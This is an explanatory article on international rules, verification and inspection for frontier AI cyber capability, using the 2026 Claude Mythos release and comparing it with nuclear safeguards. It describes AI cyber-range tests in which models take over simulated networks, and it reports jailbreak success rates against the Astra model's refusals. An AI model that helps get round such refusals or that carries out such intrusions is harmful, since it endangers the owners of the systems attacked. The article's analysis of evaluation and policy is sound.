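# International Coordination on Frontier AI Cyber Risk: Verification, Inspection and Shared Rules

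## How Claude Mythos exposed the lack of common rules

International coordination on frontier AI cyber risk is the attempt by states to agree on how to handle AI models that can break into computer systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build them, but the software these models can attack runs in every country. As of October 2026, no treaty limits the models' cyber capability, meaning their ability to find software flaws, write code that exploits them and carry out the steps of an intrusion or a defence. No international body inspects the companies either. Finance ministries and central banks began to worry about this gap in April 2026, when Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public.

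### Models, weights and software flaws

A developer trains a model by running an enormous calculation over text, computer code and other data, adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Few organisations can afford the compute to train a frontier model, but running a finished one takes far less, so a copy of the weights is very valuable to anyone who could not have trained the model.

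Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall these open-weight models or see how people use them. Anthropic instead keeps its models' weights on servers that it or its cloud partners run. Customers send requests to these servers and receive answers, but never the weights. The developer can therefore choose who gets an account, use software to filter out dangerous requests and answers, and close an account that someone misuses. These controls depend on keeping unauthorised users out of the accounts. Within two weeks of the announcement, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised users had gained access to a version of Mythos, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* traced the break-in to one of the company's vendors.

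A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a system do something its makers did not intend. If the makers do not know about the flaw, security specialists call it a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. An exploit is the code or input that uses a vulnerability.

One flaw that Mythos found shows the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. It had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but did not check the start. An attacker could report a start about two billion places away from the real one, far enough for a subtraction inside the program to overflow and give a result with the wrong sign. The system would then treat the same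 number as both below a gap in the data and above everything received so far. It would delete the only entry in its list of gaps, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the message with the impossible number is the exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered a connection.

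### The release of April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners that would use Mythos Preview for defence: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. These organisations were meant to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in widely shared code before other developers released models of similar capability.

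Anthropic did not set out to train a hacking tool. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the company, attribute the model's hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same gains make it better at repairing flaws. Any rule aimed at the hacking skill would therefore also affect the repair ability that defenders want.

All eleven named partners were American. By 22 April Britain was the only other country with access, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald. That access was limited to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. In May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, was still complaining that British banks had no access, teiss reported in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

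No law or agreement determined how widely Anthropic should share Mythos, and its rival OpenAI made a different choice about its own model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* compares the roughly 50 organisations that had Mythos with the thousands of vetted defenders to whom OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model less capable at finding flaws. OpenAI's choice implied that narrow access leaves most critical infrastructure undefended, while Anthropic's implied that broad access lets the capability leak. Nobody outside the two companies was responsible for deciding between these approaches, although the White House objected at the end of April to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120.

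The list has changed several times since. Anthropic added about 150 organisations at the start of June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month it shut off the successor model, Mythos 5, for every customer after a US order to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

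### Which claims outsiders could test

Most of what the public knew about Mythos in April came from Anthropic. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of severe zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the details of nearly all of them because more than 99% were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The company's estimate of more than a thousand critical flaws assumes that the unchecked reports were equally sound.

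The most striking figures on exploits also come from Anthropic's own tests. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic also had something to gain from a dramatic announcement, since investors were offering that spring to value the company at more than $900 billion. The Next Web reported that the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the launch a PR play but thought the people alarmed by its implications were right.

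The first independent government test came within days. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that Mythos was more capable than earlier models on simulated networks with no active defenders. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

By June, further evidence supported Anthropic's claim about writing exploits better than its claim about finding vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, assessed the two skills separately, since an attacker needs both. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from the developers' own reports, so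 the index is only partly independent, but its result is consistent with the British test.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase doesn't prove a leap in capability, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, showed that much smaller models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos did better than the tools the maintainers already had.

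The claim about exploits is reasonably well supported, but the claim that Mythos finds flaws earlier models could not is still unsettled. In April, almost no government could examine either claim for itself.

### How governments reacted

In the week of the announcement, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told an audience in New York on 14 April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). European Central Bank supervisors were gathering information to question banks about their defences, according to a source cited in Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). Canada's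 finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives, and the finance minister compared the threat to a closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

Mythos then dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said there that everybody wanted a framework to work within, but that she did not think one existed. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Several regulators doubted that governments would coordinate amid such geopolitical tension, and policymakers did not want to hold back a technology with large economic benefits. Bailey added that regulators may miss the target or distort the technology if they write rules too early, and may have lost control if they wait too long.

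Even central banks that cooperate closely then acted separately. Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* that in July the European Central Bank gave euro zone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks, while the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer line.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, met Anthropic at least three times in the two weeks after the announcement but did not get access to Mythos, because the two sides could not agree on how to share it. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had not been able to test the model either, though its president, Claudia Plattner, had spoken with the developers. According to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*, she expected upheaval in how vulnerabilities are handled. She thought that unknown flaws of the classic kind might even disappear in the medium term, which would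 push attackers towards other methods. She also asked whether such tools would stay on the open market at all, and called this a matter of national and European sovereignty.

China and Russia said little in public. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China was not familiar with the specifics and supported a peaceful, secure and open cyberspace. One pro-Kremlin outlet called the model "worse than a nuclear bomb". Analysts told the New York Times that Chinese researchers were following events closely and that some privately feared their country would fall further behind. They also had a practical reason for concern, since many Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies run the software in which Mythos had found flaws, and none was on Anthropic's list.

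### Verification, inspection and shared rules

The New York Times observed that there was no equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, no shared inspections and no agreed rules for something like Mythos. Under that treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An equivalent for AI would involve several things, which it helps to consider separately.

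A shared rule is a commitment that several parties accept about their own conduct. For example, governments could promise to warn one another before a company on their territory releases a model above a certain level of cyber capability. Verification is judging whether a party keeps an agreement, using evidence such as satellite pictures, trade records or published documents. Inspection is verification by people or instruments that the inspected party admits to its sites or systems.

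Mythos shows how each can exist without the others. The European Union had a rule, but the Commission could not run the model to check whether Anthropic's risk assessment was right. Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the code obliged it to assess and mitigate risks even from a service it might not offer in Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). The Commission's AI Office would gain enforcement powers only in August, and Regnier said the Commission would then ensure it had access if it needed it, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported.

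By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, as an inspector would. It could measure Mythos's capabilities, but no agreement set limits on them, so it could not judge compliance. Anthropic could have refused the test, and a worse result would not have obliged the company to change anything.

Anthropic also offered a limited form of verification that required no inspector or rule between states. For flaws it could not yet describe publicly, it published a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. Changing a single letter of the document gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The company promised to publish each document once the repair process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's makers. Anyone without access to Anthropic's systems can then recompute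 the string and confirm that the company already held that document in April. The method cannot establish that the flaw was serious, or that Mythos found it without human help.

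## What nuclear verification consists of

Proposals for nuclear-style verification of AI often blend two systems with different purposes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates them. Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Under arms control verification, nuclear-armed states check one another's compliance with promises to limit their nuclear weapons or stop testing them.

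Safeguards follow much the same pattern in most countries, and an international body draws the conclusions. In arms control, negotiators write a new verification protocol for each agreement, and the parties judge for themselves whether the other side has kept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on safeguards alone and involves no warhead inspections.

### The treaty's bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five of the treaty's eleven articles contain the bargain between the two classes.

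Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. It also forbids every member from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless safeguards will cover the material. Exporting countries have since agreed lists of the goods that trigger this condition.

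In return, under Article IV, the non-nuclear-weapon states keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can share equipment and knowledge commit to doing so. The article does not specify whether this right extends to enriching uranium, although the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or numerical targets.

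Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. In return, they get access to civilian technology, a promise of disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours have done the same. The five nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to their allies, but keep their own arsenals while they negotiate. The IAEA can check the non-nuclear-weapon states' promise in Article II because Article III gives it access, but no one is responsible for checking compliance with Articles I and VI.

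The five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA into some civilian sites under voluntary agreements. Each state lists eligible facilities, and the agency picks from the list. The states can also withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that material in the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow.

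### Safeguards step by step

Most non-nuclear-weapon members have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities anywhere under the state's control, whether or not the state has declared it. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes the procedures.

The state starts by declaring its nuclear facilities and material to the agency. It provides the design of each facility, and inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches. The operator divides the plant into zones called material balance areas, measures the material that enters and leaves each one, and keeps a ledger. The state reports to the agency every change in stock and the results of each full stocktaking.

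Inspectors then compare the ledger with the state's reports and with what is physically there. They count and weigh containers, measure the radiation from the contents, and send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. Spent fuel under water produces a blue glow, so an inspector with the right viewing device can tell it from a dummy. The agency also plans for other tricks, such as an operator borrowing material from another plant in the country for the length of the inspection.

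Inspectors do not have to measure every container. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the agency wants to notice if 8 kg has gone. To remove that much, the operator would have to empty at least four cans. The glossary gives the number of cans to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the smallest number that must be empty for the loss to reach 8 kg, and β is the chance of missing the loss that the agency will tolerate. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check 44 cans. For a 20% chance, which the IAEA's 2001 glossary listed as the "low" level, they need only six. The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises an emptied can. If the operator instead takes a little from every can, inspectors need more precise measurements to notice.

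Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. The simpler seals join the ends of a wire looped around a container, so inspectors can tell afterwards whether anyone has opened it. Electronic seals continuously monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log each opening. A broken seal does not prove that anyone took material, so inspectors measure the contents again to find out.

Environmental sampling can reveal work that a state never declared. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with very clean cotton cloth, and laboratories analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The proportions of uranium isotopes, which are uranium atoms with different masses, can show how enriched the material was. Inspectors also wipe their own hands and clothes before they enter, in case they are carrying particles from another site.

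Each year the IAEA's staff draw a conclusion about each state and report it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The agency can do little more than withdraw its assistance. Sanctions depend on the council, where the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons each have a veto.

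### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for manufacturing losses. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if it had already built and tested everything else.

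For uranium, the amounts refer to uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises its share. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 glossary, and the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in compounds | One month |
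| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, not in spent fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection goals applied to states where the agency could not rule out undeclared nuclear activity. It allowed itself more time in other states. Since 2014, it has tailored every new inspection plan to the individual state, taking account of the state's industry and record of cooperation.

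The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces these numbers to advisers who proposed them in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and argues that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. By the agency's own figures, a state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could also shape it into weapon parts within ten days, while the goal for detecting the diversion was a month.

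### A material balance with numbers

At a reactor, staff can count whole fuel assemblies, so the books should balance exactly. A plant that handles plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid is harder to check. Some of the material sticks in pipes and filters or ends up in scrap, and every measurement has an error. The agency expects a small discrepancy at such plants and calls it material unaccounted for:

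material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, so its books show 210 kg at the end of the year. The staff measure everything in the building and find 206 kg. The material unaccounted for is 4 kg, or half a significant quantity.

This gap may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects measurement error at plutonium fuel factories to have a standard deviation of 0.5%, which is 4 kg for the 800 kg that passed through this factory. An honest operator would therefore often report a gap this large.

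Now suppose that the operator did take 8 kg. If the agency sets its alarm so that an honest factory triggers it in only one year out of twenty, the alarm goes off at about 6.6 kg, and the chance of catching the theft is about 64%. (This assumes that errors follow the usual bell curve and that the agency looks at nothing but one annual balance.)

The method gets weaker as plants get larger. For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the expected standard deviation is 1%. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%, so the annual balance would be almost useless for detecting the loss. The IAEA therefore backs up the accounts at large plants with more frequent stocktaking, cameras, and radiation detectors that run without an inspector present.

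### Checks between states that have the weapons

Arms control verification has ranged from inspectors living outside a rival's missile factory to sensors thousands of kilometres away. Panda and McKeon put the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 at the intrusive end. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. After the elimination period, even one such missile was a violation, so inspectors did not have to agree on how many the other side had left.

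Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors from each side watched the other's missiles being destroyed, visited former bases at short notice, and continuously monitored one factory in each country. At Votkinsk, in Russia, American inspectors X-rayed outgoing containers because the factory still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one. The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

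New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited weapons without banning them, so the two sides had to agree on how to count them. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) gives the limits as 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile counted as the number of warheads on it, while each bomber counted as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry. The bomber rule meant that neither side had to inspect the bombs in storage, but also that the true total could exceed 1,550.

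The two countries exchanged lists that identified each of their missiles by a unique number, and notified each other when they moved one. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could put covers over the warheads, which let the inspectors confirm the number without seeing how the warheads worked.

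The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies mainly on remote sensors. Seismometers pick up the shock of an underground explosion, underwater microphones detect sound in the oceans, and other stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Analysts can locate the source by comparing when the signal reached different stations. A seismic record alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so further stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network already operates, but the treaty has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, partly because states disagreed over how many inspections to allow.

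### What safeguards have caught and missed

Iraq exposed the worst weakness in the original system. The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but it had few means of checking whether it was complete. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the regular inspections had not covered.

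In response, the agency started a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places beyond its declared facilities, where they may take environmental samples. If the agency then finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The NPT does not require states to accept the protocol, so the strongest checks apply only to those that agree to them.

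In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of a false declaration but could not make the country comply. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two sites that probably held the waste, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the programme but later collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X of the treaty lets a member leave at three months' notice, so a state can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave.

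Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the dispute over its nuclear programme grew. After an opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. A deal in 2015 gave the agency unusually broad access in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later reduced that access.

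The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began with American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that by late May 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites the United States had bombed. Iran had enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade, though it insists its programme is civilian. The longer inspectors are kept out, the harder it is to re-establish how much material there is and where it went.

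India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all have nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects only the plants and materials that these countries have placed under safeguards, often as a condition of buying them abroad. It draws no conclusion about the rest of their programmes.

Even so, the record is better than these cases suggest. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, and three never joined the treaty. The ninth, North Korea, is the only country that joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state and went on to build a bomb. South Africa had built six, but it dismantled them before it joined in 1991, and the IAEA then spent years checking its material and records. Safeguards are only part of the reason for this record, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's weapons or never wanted their own. But inspectors gave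 such countries a reason to believe that their neighbours weren't building bombs either.

### New START and the NPT in late 2026

Panda and McKeon argue that politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has, and there have been new examples in 2026. New START expired on 5 February, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. The United States and Russia had suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also ended data exchanges, although both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

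Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refuses to take part while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia replied that the treaty should then include Britain and France too. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

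In October, Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). On 16 November, the American ambassador to NATO still described a treaty among all the nuclear powers as only a possibility, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

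The NPT remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. They hold a review conference roughly every five years and adopt its final document by consensus. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without one, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) noted that members last adopted a final document in 2010.

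The chair did not say who had blocked agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock over Iran, while Jiji Press pointed to differences over disarmament. The drafts support both explanations. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the text failed even after negotiators removed a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

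The failure does not release any member from its obligations, and the IAEA's safeguards agreements do not depend on a final document. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute in late November, found that after the conference members were still split over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, the three parts of the original bargain.

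## What an agreement on AI cyber capability could limit

Nuclear agreements limit things that inspectors can count or weigh, such as missiles, warheads and kilograms of plutonium. A model's cyber capability isn't physical, so negotiators would first have to decide what to limit. They could choose from at least five options, covering stages from a model's training to its use against a target. The rules in this table are illustrations.

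| Object | Example of a rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Developers notify the other parties before any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | A company completes a larger run in secret |
| Models above a capability threshold | Nobody releases a model that can take over a test network in half of its attempts | A company releases a model that it knows can do so |
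| Holding and protection of weights | Developers keep the weights of listed models on secured servers, and states do not steal them | An intelligence service copies a developer's weights |
| Access | Only vetted defenders use a model with its cyber filters switched off | A developer opens such an account for an unvetted customer |
| Use against other states | No state uses a model to sabotage another's hospitals or power grid | A military unit shuts down a foreign power station |

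An agreement could set a compute threshold, which limits the compute used to train a model, or a capability threshold, which limits what the finished model can do. Rules on weights and rules on access are easy to confuse. They differ because a developer can close an account at any time but cannot take back a copy of the weights. A rule on use covers only what a state does with a model, regardless of who owns it.

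### Hard cases for compute, weights, access and use

Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

An agreement could limit the compute used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens, needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Training the finished model on another 2 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although neither run exceeds the threshold by itself. EU law counts the cumulative total, but if a company in one country published the first model and a company in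 another did the later training, an agreement between states would still have to specify which of them had broken the rule. Compute is also an indirect guide to hacking skill, and developers need less of it each year to reach the same result.

A rule on model weights would resemble the physical protection of plutonium, but theft would be harder to detect. Inspectors can sometimes detect missing plutonium by comparing the amount on site with the records, whereas copying a file of weights leaves the original unchanged. A developer could follow every agreed security measure and learn a year later, from an informer, that a foreign intelligence service had held a copy all along. The developer would have complied with the rule on protection, the foreign government could deny breaking the rule on theft, and an inventory would not show whether it had.

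Developers already set access rules for their own customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. When OpenAI tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some determined users could therefore still get help even if a developer enforced an access rule in good faith.

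Deciding which users to approve is even harder. If an approved American bank hires a security firm whose staff work in several countries, the bank may comply with a rule about organisations but break one about nationalities. The American order of June 2026 on Mythos 5 concerned nationality.

A ban on certain uses would not restrict the models themselves and would build on existing norms about state hacking. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. To call any of these a violation, the victim would have to show that a state was responsible and that the agreement covered the act. The second is hard to show if defenders catch the intruder early. An intruder who has just taken over an administrator's account has followed the same steps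 whether the aim is to read email or to wipe the servers, so the victim cannot tell whether the intruder has broken an agreement that bans sabotage but not espionage.

### The 32-step test network

A capability threshold addresses governments' concerns most directly, but it requires a test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber capability since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model had completed one before April 2025.

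A real intrusion involves many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already got past the outer defences. It has to explore, find weaknesses and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. The designers planted a route of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators count how many steps the model completes within a limit of 100 million tokens.

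Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route, in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the weights saved at one point in training). In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table includes their scores from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

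| Model | Results published | Complete solutions | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

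The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, not on its industrial equipment. By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models had solved The Last Ones, and the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average.

AISI had by then begun to build harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each computer for malicious activity. Its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The model has to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

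On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run on a cyber range that specialists had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours evidently refers to an unusually quick run.

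### Why a score is not like an enrichment level

Uranium enrichment is a ratio of atoms, so two competent laboratories that measure the same sample will get the same answer within a small, known error. A cyber score depends on the model, its tools, its budget and the target, and changing any of these can change the score.

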